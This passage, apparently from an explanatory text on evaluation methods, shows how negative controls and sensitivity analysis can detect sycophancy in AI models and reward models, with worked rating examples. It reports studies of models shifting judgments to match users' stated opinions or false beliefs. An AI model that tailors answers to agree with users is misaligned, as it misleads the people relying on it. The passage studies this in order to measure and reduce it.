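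*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models judge the same text after the user says they like or dislike it. Penalizing sycophancy in the reward made the judgments depend less on the user's opinion.

Negative controls can also expose confounding in a log. Suppose an analyst estimates that agreement raises approval by 35 points. The analyst can repeat the calculation with the user's rating of the previous answer, given before the agreeing one appeared. Agreement can't have affected that rating, so the estimate should be about zero. If it is 15 points, users who receive agreeing answers probably rate everything more generously, and part of the 35 points is confounding.

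A result of zero is informative only if the control could have detected a bias. Shapira and colleagues told frontier models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models about equally in both cases, which suggests that their answers weren't simply tailored to please the reader. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would see the answer, since a model that overlooked the instruction would have produced the same result. Likewise, a reward model that passes a test on multiplication may still favor answers that agree with users who are wrong about antibiotics, because it is less sure of the correct answer.

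### How strong would a hidden bias have to be?

Some biases are undetectable with any control. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such a bias would have to be to change the conclusion, which here is the ranking of two answers.

In one version of the thousand chats, corrections had 30 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, and agreeing answers had 40 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. The recorded odds of approval are therefore 3 for corrections and 1.33 for agreeing answers, a factor of 2.25. The response ratio is the rate at which users who approve leave a rating, divided by the rate for users who disapprove. If this ratio is more than 2.25 times as high for corrections as for agreeing answers, users actually prefer the agreeing answers.

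The company can judge whether that is likely by working out how users would have to behave. Suppose 10 percent of users who like an answer rate it, whichever answer they see, and 30 percent of users who dislike the agreeing answer rate it. The ranking then reverses if fewer than about 13 percent of users who dislike the correction rate it. That could easily happen if annoyed users tend to close the window, so the company shouldn't rely on this ranking without surveying users who left no rating.

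The same analysis can show that a ranking is robust. Suppose experts check whether both answers accomplish the task, and they pass 80 percent of the corrections and 20 percent of the agreeing answers. Assuming they judged the corrections accurately, the ranking would reverse only if they had wrongly failed more than three-quarters of the agreeing answers that worked.
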